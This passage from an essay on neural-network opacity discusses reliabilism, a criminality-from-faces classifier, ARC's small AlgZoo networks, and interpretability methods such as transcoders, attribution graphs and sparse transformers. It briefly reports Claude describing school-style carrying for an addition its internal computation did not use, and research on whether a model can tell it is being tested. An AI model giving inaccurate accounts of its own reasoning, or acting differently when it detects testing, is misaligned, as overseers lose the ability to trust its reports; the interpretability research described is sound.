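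Another of Durán's examples shows why he thinks the first two types aren't enough. A network that predicted pneumonia risk rated patients with asthma as low-risk. This was statistically accurate, but only because these patients had received different care. Doctors had assumed that the predictions compared patients who got the same care. If a hospital had sent asthma patients home because of their low scores, it would have taken away the treatment that kept their risk low. Durán presents this as a case for social scrutiny. It also supports some transparency, because the doctors could object only once somebody had found out how the model handled asthma.

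### A network that sorted faces

Durán's main example of an unreliable algorithm is a network that Wu and Zhang (2016) trained to classify faces as criminal or non-criminal. They used ID photos of 1,856 Chinese men between 18 and 55, and labelled 730 of the men as criminals. Durán reports that the network had an AUC of 0.954 and wrongly infers that it classified about 95% of the faces correctly. Wu and Zhang report the share of correct classifications separately, as 89.51%.

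AUC, short for "area under the curve", measures how well a system ranks cases. It is the probability that a randomly chosen criminal in the data gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-criminal. Suppose two criminals score 0.4 and 0.3, and two non-criminals score 0.2 and 0.1. The ranking is perfect, so the AUC is 1. But if the system calls people criminal only when they score above 0.5, it labels all four non-criminal and gets half of them wrong.

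For Wu and Zhang's network, the difference between 95.4% and 89.51% accuracy is about 110 faces. The lower figure still sounds impressive, because labelling every man as non-criminal would have been right only 61% of the time.

The error does not undermine Durán's argument, because he holds that no accuracy score could justify calling someone a criminal from their face. What counts as a crime depends on laws and social conditions, and the network used nothing from criminology or psychology. It therefore lacks the second type of indicator, though he thinks it does well on the first.

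The technical evidence was poor as well. Bowyer, King and colleagues (2020), in *The "Criminality from Face" Illusion*, point out that all the non-criminals' photos came from the internet and all the criminals' photos from the police, so the network could score well by detecting any consistent difference between the two sources. Wu and Zhang say that most of the internet photos were official portraits, such as those on the websites of law firms and estate agents. They also mention that their Chinese students and colleagues found typical non-criminal faces somewhat more relaxed. A faint smile widens the angle between lines drawn from the tip of the nose to the corners of the mouth. This angle was one of the features that best separated the groups, and it was roughly a fifth smaller for the criminals.

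Wu and Zhang had tried to rule out such problems. They retrained the classifiers on the same photos with random labels, and accuracy fell to 48%. They concluded that the original result wasn't due to overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples instead of learning a general pattern. But random labels also break the link between label and source, so the accuracy of a network that had learned to recognise the source would fall too. They also added visible noise to the photos to hide traces of particular cameras, though such noise doesn't remove a smile. The network's accuracy fell to 76.88%.

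Bowyer and colleagues showed how easily this sort of mistake happens. They trained a simple classifier on the directions of the edges in 1,721 police mugshots and 1,721 photos of faces from another collection, and it distinguished the two sets with 95.86% accuracy. They then ran a kind of test that Wu and Zhang didn't, giving the classifier 689 photos from a third collection, in which they expected almost nobody to have a conviction. It labelled 63% of them as criminal. Researchers can run this test without a theory of crime and without looking inside the classifier, so it counts in favour of evidence gathered from outside a model.

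Durán goes further and claims that transparency would justify the belief that a man is a criminal, by showing which facial features led to the label, whereas reliabilism shows that the network is unreliable. This comparison is unfair, because knowing which features the network used gives nobody a reason to think that those features indicate crime, and may give them a reason to doubt it. If the network relied on a faint smile, few people would still believe its labels. Bowyer and colleagues expect that an explanation of such a system would be nonsensical and might alert its creator to the flaw, and Durán concedes something similar in a footnote.

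The example also shows a problem with his definition of reliability. In a reply to critics, Wu and Zhang calculated the chance that a flagged man would be a criminal if the network worked as well on the general population as on their photos. They assumed that 0.36% of men are criminals and that the network flags 89% of criminals and 7% of other men. Among 100,000 men, it would then flag 320 of the 360 criminals and 6,975 of the 99,640 others, so only 4.39% of the flagged men would be criminals.

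On these figures the network would still classify about 93% of all men correctly, because it would clear most of the innocent ones. It would produce true outputs most of the time and so meet Durán's definition, yet someone who believed its accusations would nearly always be wrong. Reliabilists therefore need to ask how often an algorithm is right when it gives a particular kind of answer, not just how often it is right overall.

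### Doctors are opaque too

Anyone who demands transparency from algorithms must consider that a doctor's reasoning is hidden too. Søgaard imagines a doctor called Mary. By coincidence, every patient with sleep apnea she has seen had bushy eyebrows. Eric, who also has bushy eyebrows, tells her that his breathing at night is shallow and infrequent, and she diagnoses sleep apnea. He complains to the National Board of Health because he noticed her constantly looking at his eyebrows.

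The board has no good way to find out whether the eyebrows influenced Mary. She may not know herself, because people's reports of their own reasons can be unreliable, and she may have forgotten what her earlier patients looked like. Engineers, by contrast, can print out everything a network computes. Søgaard concludes that networks are less opaque than people in practice, though he admits that the printout is far too long for anyone to understand.

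His conclusion is easier to accept if one thinks about experimenting on an algorithm instead of reading a printout of it. If a network had diagnosed Eric from a photograph, an engineer could change only the eyebrows and run the network again, but Mary can't examine Eric again as if she had never met him.

People trust doctors because of their exams, licences and record with patients, which are much like reliability indicators. So Durán and Jongsma can say that they ask no less of an algorithm than patients already ask of a doctor. But an exam is good evidence about a doctor partly because people know roughly how other people learn and what mistakes they make. A network may do well on a set of photographs by recognising which hospital each one came from, which a dermatologist is unlikely to do. The same score is therefore weaker evidence that the network is reliable, unless someone has also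 tested it on photographs from other hospitals.

Véliz and colleagues describe another difference between black boxes and aspirin, which doctors used long before anyone understood how it works. Aspirin works the same way from one year to the next, but many algorithms change as they receive new data, so a hospital may have to repeat its tests.

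## Whether small networks are easy to understand

Søgaard's hypothesis that small models are never opaque would be false if experts could work through a small network by hand and still not explain it. The best candidates for such a network come from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which tries to explain the behaviour of neural networks from their parameters. ARC's *AlgZoo*, which Jacob Hilton presented in January 2026, is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks. The largest one that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. ARC failed to fully understand one with 432 parameters despite substantial effort, and K3.1 Pro has about 6.5 billion times as many parameters as that network.

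### Finding the second-largest number

The networks that ARC has studied longest find the position of the second-largest number in a list. For the list 4, 9, 7 the right answer is the third position. These networks are recurrent, which means that they read the list one number at a time and update a short row of stored values, the hidden state, after each number. With d units in the hidden state and n numbers in the list, the equations are:

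h₀ = 0

hₜ₊₁ = ReLU(W_hh hₜ + W_hi xₜ)

outputs = W_oh hₙ

ReLU, the zero rule from the spam filter, turns negative results into zero. W_hi holds d parameters that multiply the new number, W_hh holds d × d parameters that mix the old values, and W_oh holds n × d parameters that turn the final state into one score per position. The position with the highest score is the network's answer. The network has d + d² + nd parameters in total, or 10 with two units and a list of two numbers.

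The second-largest of two numbers is just the smaller one, so this task could hardly be easier. ARC wrote a version by hand that always gets it right. If A and B are the two units and x is the new number, its parameters amount to this:

- new A = ReLU(−A + B + x)
- new B = ReLU(A − B − x)
- score for the first position = A − B
- score for the second position = B − A

In this example, the inputs are 3 and 1, and both units start at 0. After the 3, A is 3 and B is −3, which becomes 0, so the hidden state is (3, 0). After the 1, A is −3 + 0 + 1 = −2, which becomes 0, and B is 3 − 0 − 1 = 2, so the state is (0, 2). The scores are −2 and 2, so the network picks the second position, which holds the 1.

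This always works, for a simple reason. If the first number is p and the second is q, the scores are q − p and p − q, whatever the signs of p and q, so the first score is higher exactly when p is less than q.

Training produced a less tidy version, which gets about one pair in 13,000 wrong. ARC explained it by looking at the difference between the two scores, which always has the form a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where a₀ and a₁ are positive. Their values depend on which units are on, and this divides the possible inputs into six regions. In four of them, knowing which of a₀ and a₁ is larger is enough to show that the network's answer is right. The other two contain the near-ties, and there the network is reliable only if a₀ and a₁ are almost equal. They differ by about one part in 2,048, so the network can go wrong only when x₀ and x₁ are within about 0.05% of each other. ARC used this to calculate an error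 rate of 1 in 2π × 2,048, or about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate.

### ARC's standard for full understanding

ARC treats an explanation of a network as an estimate of its performance worked out from its parameters, and calls such an estimate mechanistic. The usual alternative is sampling, which means running the network on many inputs and counting its mistakes. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, another post by ARC, says that a mechanistic estimate must never assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. It also says that ARC has no clear definition of "mechanistic".

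A mechanistic estimate can be poor. For example, someone who knows only that a network chooses among ten positions could estimate its accuracy at 10%. ARC therefore tests whether a mechanistic estimate or sampling gets closer to the truth for the same amount of computing. For the ten-parameter network, the mechanistic estimate took a handful of operations to reach a precision that would have taken tens of thousands of sample runs.

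ARC's standard for *full* understanding is harder to meet. It measures, in bits, how much an explanation relies on coincidence. A fact that had a one-in-two chance of being true adds one bit, and a fact with a one-in-2,048 chance adds 11. The bit counts for the ten-parameter network are as follows.

| What ARC checked | Bits |
|---|---|
| The signs of the ten parameters | 10 |
| Whether each of the four parameters in W_hh is above or below 1 in size | 4 |
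| Which of a₀ and a₁ is larger, in four regions | 4 |
| That a₀ and a₁ are equal to one part in 2,048, in two regions | 22 |
| Total | 40 |

ARC considers a network fully understood if this total, plus any surprise the explanation leaves over, is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the network. ARC's reasoning is that training can produce only so many coincidences, so an explanation that relies on more than that must leave out some reason for them.

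ARC didn't measure the optimisation in this case. It says 40 bits "plausibly" matches, because training probably had to make a₀ and a₁ nearly equal to get such a low error rate. The storage size of the parameters sets only a loose upper limit, since ten ordinary 32-bit numbers take 320 bits.

ARC's analysis of the ten-parameter network was mostly brute force, since it went through the regions one by one. In deeper networks the number of regions grows exponentially, and a list of them would soon take more bits than the parameters. Under the standard, ARC wouldn't count such a list as understanding, even if every line were correct. Beisbart made much the same point with the example of Susan, who has checked every step of a simulation but may still not understand the outcome.

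The 32-parameter network has four units, takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5% of the time. Brute force was already inadequate for this network. ARC made more progress by using approximate symmetries in the network to reduce the number of separate calculations, and its estimate was roughly as efficient as sampling. ARC is less sure that it fully understands this network, but it learned enough to build an improved version by hand that is right 99.99% of the time.

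### What ARC found in the 432-parameter network

The next network has 16 units, reads ten numbers and gives the right position 95.3% of the time. Here ARC looked for groups of units that do something recognisable. Units 2 and 4 take almost no input from the other 14, and their parameters are close to whole numbers:

- new unit 2 = unit 2 + unit 4
- new unit 4 = ReLU(x − unit 2 − unit 4)

Unit 7 also depends on units 2 and 4, and its new value is ReLU(unit 2 + unit 4 − x). On a list that begins 2, 5, 3, the three units take these values.

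| After reading | Unit 2 | Unit 4 | Unit 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | 0 | 2 |

Units 2 and 4 always add up to the largest number so far (or to zero, if no number has been positive). Unit 7 holds that maximum minus the newest number. Units 6 and 1 do the same as unit 7, except that unit 6 ignores the number just before the newest, and unit 1 ignores only the one before that.

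Ignoring a number is useful for this task because the maximum of a list without its largest number is the second-largest. ARC used this idea to hand-build a network that computes the maximum with each of the ten numbers left out in turn. The network has 22 units and is right 99% of the time.

The analysis stalled after ARC had made sense of five units. Most of the other 11 have dense connections and don't separate into neat groups. ARC couldn't match most of the trained network's units to units in the handmade one, so it isn't clear how far the two work in the same way. It had also rounded parameters that were close to whole numbers, and the resulting errors matter more for the more complicated units. Most importantly, ARC couldn't derive the figure of 95.3% from the parameters. ARC says that even matching the efficiency of sampling on this network would be a major research breakthrough.

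### Attempts by other people

ARC published the networks partly as a challenge, and two readers took it up in the comments under *AlgZoo*. One found that units 1, 6, 7 and 8 closely follow a simple formula that combines the largest and second-largest numbers so far, with coefficients that depend on how long ago the largest appeared. The formula accounts for 99.2% of the variation in those units, though nearer 95% in some subsets. The reader only partly understood how the parameters produce this behaviour, had not looked at ten of the units, and did not know how the network tracks the position of the second-largest number.

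Another reader, Keane, worked on that question of position and found that the hidden state moves along a spiral as the network processes the sequence, and that the output parameters convert its angle into a position. A correction about a quarter as large distinguishes the case where the largest number comes before the second-largest from the case where it comes after. Switching off almost any unit hurt accuracy badly, so the 11 units that ARC had left unexplained contribute to the network's performance.

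This is real progress, and someone in the thread asked Keane to turn it into an estimate of the network's accuracy. He would have to deduce the patterns from the weights rather than just observe them. Keane then worked out which units are on at each step, which reduces the network to multiplication and addition for any given pair of positions. He wasn't sure he had done what was asked, and he gave no accuracy figure.

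Keane's analysis also can't explain why the network fails on about one list in 21, though it may explain how the network succeeds on the rest. He had noticed that the network is right 100% of the time if he sets every input except the two largest to zero, so the mistakes must come from the other eight numbers. His later calculation leaves those out, because it takes only two values as input.

Others have since built on the collection or studied similar networks. *candle-mi 0.1.8*, an open-source programming library, includes code that scores explanations of AlgZoo networks by ARC's measures. This makes new explanations easier to check but doesn't provide one. *Exact Solutions and Topological Phase Transitions to Boolean Logic in Minimal RNNs* (2026) studies very small recurrent networks that carry out logical operations. It reports that whole regions of parameter values carry out these operations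 exactly, so training doesn't have to hit a precise point. The general problem of how a network that computes with continuous values encodes exact logic is still, according to the paper, a central open challenge.

### Earlier networks that people did explain

Researchers had published detailed explanations of small trained networks before AlgZoo. The best-known concerns modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock, so 9 + 5 = 2 on a 12-hour dial. Neel Nanda and colleagues reported in 2023 that a network trained on this kind of sum had learned to add by rotation. On the 12-hour dial, 9 is a turn of 270 degrees and 5 is a turn of 150. Together they make 420 degrees, a full circle plus 60 degrees, which is 2 o'clock. Other researchers analysed networks that check whether brackets balance, or that perform the more general operations of mathematical groups.

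ARC acknowledges that these earlier analyses aimed at full understanding and doesn't say they were wrong, but it doesn't think the field is close to fully understanding the AlgZoo networks in ARC's sense. The analyses show that training sometimes produces a method that people can recognise and state. But modular addition already had a rich mathematical theory, so the researchers had good candidates for what the network might be doing. Chang and colleagues had the same advantage with their particle collisions.

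### A calculation that people can check and can't explain

The 432-parameter network performs 16 × 16 + 16 = 272 multiplications for each input number. Ten numbers take 2,720 multiplications and the output takes another 160, for a total of 2,880, plus about 2,700 additions. At one operation a second, a person would finish in just over an hour and a half. With realistic decimals and a pencil, it would take days, but that is still an ordinary amount of work. A person could read all the parameters in about seven minutes.

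So a person can survey this network in Tymoczko's sense, by definitively checking its calculation by hand. That would show that the network computed its answer correctly from its parameters, but not why those parameters produce the second-largest number 95.3% of the time. There had been no agreed example of a computation that is short enough to check by hand but follows a procedure people don't know, and this network is the best candidate so far.

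Søgaard could answer that even a sixteen-unit network is too large to survey. Over ten steps, its units produce 160 on-or-off outcomes, which allow up to 2¹⁶⁰, or about 10⁴⁸, combinations, each with its own formula. Many of these combinations can never occur, but the rest are still too many for anyone to list.

But an ordinary program for the same task also has many cases. A programmer would store the largest and second-largest numbers so far, with their positions, and compare each new number with both. Ten different numbers can arrive in 3,628,800 orders, but one short argument covers them all, so nobody needs to go through them to understand the program. If a similar argument exists for the trained network, the obstacle is people's failure to find it rather than the number of cases. If none exists, the shortest good explanation of this network may be very long. Søgaard could then keep a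 version of his view, but the relevant size would be the length of the explanation, which counting parameters or steps wouldn't reveal.

### Whether ARC asks for too much

A more promising defence of the size view is that ARC's standard is stricter than Søgaard's. He asks whether experts can say why, in general, a network produces its outputs. A mechanic can explain how an engine works without deriving its fuel consumption from the blueprints, and an expert might likewise explain the 432-parameter network without deriving the 95.3% figure. ARC's five units alone are not enough for that, since they leave out most of the network. It is less clear whether they are enough once the formula and the spiral from the comments are added. Someone with a looser standard of explanation could say that the network is now partly transparent, and that a few more weeks of work would complete the explanation.

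ARC's standard is also looser than Søgaard's in one respect, because it doesn't require anyone to understand the estimate. ARC wants algorithms that produce such estimates automatically, and it describes its approach as "ambitious" and "mechanistic" but perhaps not as "interpretability". A program might one day derive the 95.3% from the weights in a way that no human could follow. The network would then meet ARC's standard but still be opaque in Søgaard's sense.

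Predicting the network's answers is also a poor test of understanding here, though it seemed a fair one for other systems. Anyone who knows the task can predict the answer 95.3% of the time by finding the second-largest number, without looking at the parameters. The test would have to use the lists the network gets wrong. An expert who could identify those lists from the weights would clearly have understood something about the network.

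How hard people have tried also matters. ARC is small, and its "substantial effort" came from a few researchers and two volunteers, which is little compared with what mathematicians have put into other hard problems. In *Returning to ARC*, the organisation's executive director argues that people have eventually understood essentially every surprising computation in mathematics and physics, and that neural networks differ from these only in quantity, a view close to Søgaard's. The director thinks explanations very likely exist, but puts the chance that they are practical to find at less than 50-50.

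### Larger networks that are easier to analyse

ARC's handmade network is a counterexample to the idea that parameter count is a good guide to opacity. With 22 units, it has 726 parameters and needs 5,280 multiplications per list, far more than the trained network that does the same job, yet its designers know what method it uses. The comparison isn't quite fair, because they knew the method before they set the parameters. A fair comparison would give both networks to experts who had seen neither.

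*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies untrained networks with random parameters. The networks have four hidden layers of 256 units and 327,680 parameters, about 760 times as many as the network that ARC could not fully understand. The method uses the parameters to calculate how the signals in each layer are distributed, starting with averages and correlations, and carries this description forward to the output. Its estimates of the average output beat sampling, in some cases by a factor of more than 100.

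This comparison doesn't establish that training, rather than size, makes networks hard to analyse, though that may be true. The two analyses have different targets, an average output and an accuracy, and the networks differ in shape. Wu and colleagues conjecture a limit on their error that rises with the ratio of layers to width. For their network that ratio is 4/256, or about 0.02. The 432-parameter network resembles one with ten layers of 16 units, which has a ratio of about 0.6, so it might have been hard to analyse even with random parameters.

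Trained networks remain harder to understand than random ones, by ARC's account. *Competing with sampling* reports some progress on trained networks with two layers. But on the page for a contest it runs with AIcrowd, a competition platform, ARC calls methods for trained networks "remarkably hard" and asks entrants to start with random ones. The post *A Mike's-Eye View* discusses using the structure that training leaves in the weights to improve an estimate. It says that ARC does not fully understand "a single non-trivial problem of this type" and that continued failure on simple examples would be a huge red flag.

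## Whether a summary of a network can replace reading all of it

ARC wants an explanation to account for everything a network does, but people rarely ask that of descriptions of other large things. A street map leaves out every brick in a city, but people trust it because anyone can walk the streets and check it. If summaries of networks could be checked in the same way, it wouldn't matter much that nobody can read 2.8 trillion parameters.

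Durán and Jongsma argue that such a map, which they call an interpretable predictor (P), can't settle the matter. P is a second algorithm that describes how the black box (A) reaches its results. For a skin-cancer detector, P might link the size, shape and colour of a mole to the label "melanoma". Someone who looks at P sees an appealing heatmap or decision tree but has no reason yet to believe that A works that way. P may have grouped the cases misleadingly or ignored a variable that matters. Durán and Jongsma conclude that P is as opaque as A, so the problem has only moved from A to P.

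### Testing a summary on the original

This argument combines two worries, that P is too complicated to survey and that P doesn't match A. A decision tree with ten questions fits on an index card, so P needn't be opaque in Durán and Jongsma's sense, even if the program that produced it is. The second worry is more serious, because a tree can be readable and still be wrong about A.

Engineers can test whether P matches A on A itself, without a third algorithm. If, according to P, unit B in the spam filter matters only when a known sender includes fewer than two links, an engineer can force B to zero and run the filter again. The friend's message with three links still scores 0.6, as P predicts. The score of a message with one link from the same friend drops from −0.2 to −0.4, so B does matter there. If the first score had changed, P would have been wrong.

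Durán and Jongsma can hardly object to this sort of evidence, because computational reliabilism lets people trust A on the basis of tests that don't involve surveying it, and the same reasoning lets them trust P. Their argument is still a good reason not to believe an explanation just because it is easy to read. It doesn't show that explanations are useless, but it does mean that trusting one depends on how good the tests are.

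### From neurons to features

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability use a network's parameters and activity to work out what it computes. Labeling each neuron in a language model, meaning each unit in the feed-forward parts, mostly fails because a typical neuron responds to several unrelated things. Researchers suspect the main cause is superposition, a kind of distributed representation in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons.

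Two numbers can represent three concepts if the concepts seldom occur together. The first concept could be (1, 0), the second (−0.5, 0.87) and the third (−0.5, −0.87). Multiplying the current pair by a concept's pair, number by number, and adding the products gives a reading of how strongly that concept is present. If only the second concept is present, its reading is about 1 and the other two are about −0.5, which setting negative readings to zero would remove. If the first two occur together, the pair is (0.5, 0.87) and their readings are only about 0.5 each. The scheme works fairly well, but someone watching only the first number would see it change with all three concepts.

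To separate the concepts again, researchers train a second network, often called a sparse dictionary. It has many more units, called features, than the layer it describes, and training penalises it for using many of them at once. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* lists work on toy models of superposition in September 2022, on features from a one-layer language model in October 2023, and on features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, in May 2024.

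In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), also at Anthropic, use a kind of dictionary called a transcoder, which imitates what a feed-forward part does. In simplified form:

a = JumpReLU(W_enc x)

ŷ = W_dec a

training minimises ‖ŷ − y‖² + λ × (penalty for active features)

Here x is the row of numbers that enters the feed-forward part, and y is the row that comes out. W_enc measures how strongly each feature is present, and JumpReLU sets the weak ones to zero. W_dec turns the remaining features into ŷ, an approximation of y. Raising λ leaves fewer features active but makes the approximation less accurate. In the version Ameisen and colleagues prefer, each feature can also contribute to the outputs of later layers.

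The largest transcoder in one study of Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token. People label a feature by reading the passages on which it is most active. If those passages are all about Texas, they call it a Texas feature.

### How a model gets from Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model might have memorised this answer from a similar sentence, or it might have identified the state first.

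To find out, they replaced the model's feed-forward parts with the transcoder and drew what they call an attribution graph. Each arrow's weight is the activity of one feature multiplied by the strength of its connection to another. If a Texas feature has an activity of 2 and its connection to a "say Austin" feature has a strength of 0.3, the arrow has a weight of 0.6. The weights of the arrows leading into a feature add up to its total input.

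Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a program removes those that contribute little to the answer. Lindsey and colleagues then grouped similar features by hand. In the simplified graph, one path went from Dallas to Texas, which joined with "capital" to lead to "say Austin". Another path went from Dallas towards Austin without passing through Texas.

So far this claim is only about the stand-in model, and Durán and Jongsma would be right to ask why anyone should believe it about Claude. Lindsey and colleagues therefore changed the original model's activity and observed the effects.

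| Change to the original model | Result |
|---|---|
| Suppress the Dallas features | Texas features weaken and "say a capital" features hardly change; the model names other state capitals |
| Suppress the "capital" features | "Say a capital" features weaken and Texas features hardly change |
| Suppress the "say a capital" features | The model completes the sentence with something other than a capital |
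| Replace the Texas features with California features | The model answers "Sacramento" |

They had found the California features by running the same analysis on a prompt about Oakland.

The Sacramento result is the most striking, but it is weaker evidence than it looks, because a strong California signal in a sentence about capitals might produce "Sacramento" even if the model usually relied on a memorised answer. The suppression tests help rule this out, since the Texas features weaken when the Dallas features do. *ADAG*, discussed below, reports that other researchers found very similar steps in Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 8B. The two-step account is therefore well supported, but it is incomplete because the model also uses the shortcut.

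Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude the symptoms of a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant and asked which further symptom to check for. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) uses this case to argue that connections between Claude's features mirror those between preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, and its symptoms. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, Claude's leading suggestion changed to decreased appetite, which fits its alternative diagnosis of a problem with the bile system. From this result, a doctor could tell which diagnosis Claude's original suggestion depended on without reading any of the model's parameters.

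### How much the stand-in misses

These examples are the successful cases. Lindsey and colleagues write that the graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even in those cases the graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

The stand-in also often gives a different answer from the original. Ameisen and colleagues measured this on a smaller, 18-layer model, using prompts that the model completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The stand-in's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of them. The match rate would presumably have been higher on easier prompts.

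To study a particular prompt, researchers add correction terms for whatever the transcoder gets wrong and copy the attention patterns from the original model. The stand-in then gives exactly the same output as the original, but only because these additions supply what it was missing. Nobody can interpret the correction terms. In one test, a user asked for malware in scrambled spelling, and nearly all the nodes for the scrambled words were correction terms, so the graph couldn't show where Claude's refusal came from.

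Removing nodes makes a graph easier to read but leaves more unexplained. Ameisen and colleagues score how much of the input to a graph's important nodes comes from features that remain in the graph. A score of 1 means that all of it does. These are the scores for one prompt about an acronym:

| Nodes kept | Completeness score |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

Søgaard's trade-off between brevity and faithfulness is visible here, and even the graph with 236 nodes is not complete.

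Copying the attention patterns causes a different problem: the graph can't explain why the model drew on one word and not another. In a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, Claude picked option B, 1945. The graph traced this choice to a feature that marks the correct option, but didn't show how the model identified that option as correct. Four months later, in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) extended the graphs to explain attention patterns in terms of features. The finding that a quarter of prompts gave useful results predates this improvement.

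The interventions have limits too. Ameisen and colleagues usually changed whole groups of features, and chose the range of layers where the change had the largest effect. They also ranked the influence of one feature on another in the graph and the effects measured in the original, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.72, where 1 would be perfect. One layer after a change, the effects in the stand-in and the original were reasonably similar, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. These results are good enough to support a rough account of the Texas example, but not to predict what any given change will do.

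A graph also explains only one token of one answer. Lindsey and colleagues say a trained person can usually get the overall picture of a graph in one or two hours. At that rate, a 500-token answer would take 500 to 1,000 hours, or roughly three to six months of full-time work. That is far less than the 3.3 million years needed to check an answer of that length from K3.1 Pro by hand, although the models differ. But many of the graphs would probably explain very little.

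Søgaard asked why a model predicts as it does in general, and a collection of graphs doesn't answer that. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude completes with "during". No feature was active on all of them, because each feature covered only some of the contexts in which the model uses the word. Larger transcoders capture more of the model, but they tended to produce even narrower features, which can make the general rule harder to find.

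### Networks with few connections

Researchers can train a network to be less tangled instead of untangling it afterward. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small language models on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest parameters in each grid and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one in a thousand parameters stayed nonzero, so each neuron had only a few connections.

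Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers each, such as whether to close a piece of text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, or set of connected parts, that could do the task. They removed a part by freezing it at its average value. The circuits in sparse models were about a sixteenth as large as those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

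The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and nine connections. In the first layer, one neuron responds to an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. In a much later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the other neuron's signal to the end of the text. The model then outputs the matching mark. When Gao and colleagues froze everything outside such circuits, the models could still do the tasks, but performance fell sharply when they froze only the circuits.

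Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. One attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over the text so far, and a second head checks whether the average is high enough for a nested list. If each opening bracket counts as 1 and every other token as 0, two brackets among ten tokens give an average of 0.2 and one gives 0.1, so a threshold between these separates nested lists from flat ones. But two brackets among 40 tokens give an average of only 0.05, so the model should mistake a long nested list for a flat one.

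The trick worked, and it also worked on ordinary models of similar ability. This is strong evidence that Gao and colleagues had understood the circuit, because they predicted a kind of error from its structure. Nobody had managed that with ARC's 432-parameter network. The result also shows that people can learn something useful from a summary about inputs that the original test never included.

When Gao and colleagues kept the number of nonzero parameters fixed and increased the model's total size, the model became more capable and easier to interpret. Total size is therefore a poor guide to how hard a model is to understand. But Søgaard's formula counts only nonzero parameters, so he could accept this result and still hold that opacity depends on how many parameters take part in the computation.

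It is unclear how far the method will scale. Gao and colleagues explained three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day of a researcher's time. They found it hard to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters, and they think the inefficiency of such models makes them unlikely ever to match the best ordinary ones. When leogao (2025) announced the work on the Alignment Forum, Daniel Kokotajlo asked how it would scale to something like a model's high-level goals, which presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels.

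A possible way around this drawback is to train a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with translators between their layers, so that people can read the sparse model instead. The results are preliminary. Because the sparse model is a stand-in, researchers again have to test whether it works the way the original does.

### Leaving the reading to machines

People read slowly, so researchers increasingly use AI systems to read networks for them. Asking the model how it reached its answer would take the least work, but models can be wrong about this. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that when Claude was asked how it had added 36 and 59, it described the school method of carrying the 1. The graph of its computation instead showed one path that estimated the rough size of the sum and another that worked out its last digit.

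Ameisen and colleagues tested the graph's account by suppressing some of the model's features. When they suppressed the features for numbers ending in 6, the model answered 98, as if the last digits had been 9 and 9. When they suppressed the features for numbers ending in 9, the model should by the same logic have answered 92, as if the last digits had been 6 and 6, but it answered 91. The graph described the addition better than Claude's own account did, but not exactly.

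A separate AI system can read the graph instead. In March 2025, Ameisen and colleagues still found human labels more reliable than automatic ones, and no automatic method of grouping features worked well enough for all their cases. *ADAG* (2026) automated the whole process, from tracing a graph to grouping its parts and describing them in words. It tested the descriptions against human-labelled groups in the Dallas example, then ran the system on a set of questions about capitals. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) also uses language models to annotate graphs.

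The reading can go down to single parameters. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), a language model writes a description of what one parameter does, and the pipeline checks the description on text the model hasn't seen. The descriptions passed for a substantial share of the nonzero parameters in sparse models, a far larger share than in ordinary models.

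Durán and Jongsma's argument is strongest when a model writes the summary, because that model is a black box as large as the network it describes. Anthropic, for example, has trained Claude to turn its own internal states into readable text. Nobody can survey the process that produces such a description, and a fluent description can be false. But people don't have to trust the model if they can test its descriptions. Duede and Davey made a similar point about a language model that writes a proof for another program to check. Experiments that intervene on the network are a weaker check, because they cover only some prompts, while a proof checker goes through every inference.

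Whether a machine's survey of a network counts as a survey depends on what people get from it. Tymoczko's requirement was about what mathematicians could check for themselves. If it were enough for a machine to go through every step, every network would already be surveyable, because a computer repeats all the arithmetic when it reruns a forward pass. A machine meets Tymoczko's requirement in part if it returns a page about how a network closes quotation marks, with a test people can run for each claim. Labelling every parameter of K3.1 Pro doesn't meet the requirement, since nobody could read all the labels. If the machine reports only that it found nothing wrong, people have no account of how the network works, and they are relying on the machine's track record as a doctor relies on dose-AI's.

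### Full understanding or useful tools

Researchers disagree about what to aim for because complete explanations take so much work. Neel Nanda, whose account of modular addition is one of the best-known attempts at full understanding, now leads a team at Google DeepMind that has largely given up that aim. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes the team's change from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to work on specific safety problems, using measurable tasks to test whether a method helps.

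In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda cites Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 could tell that it was being tested. A researcher who wants to know whether this awareness affects the model's behaviour has to find the relevant representation and suppress it, but doesn't need to know how the model adds or rhymes.

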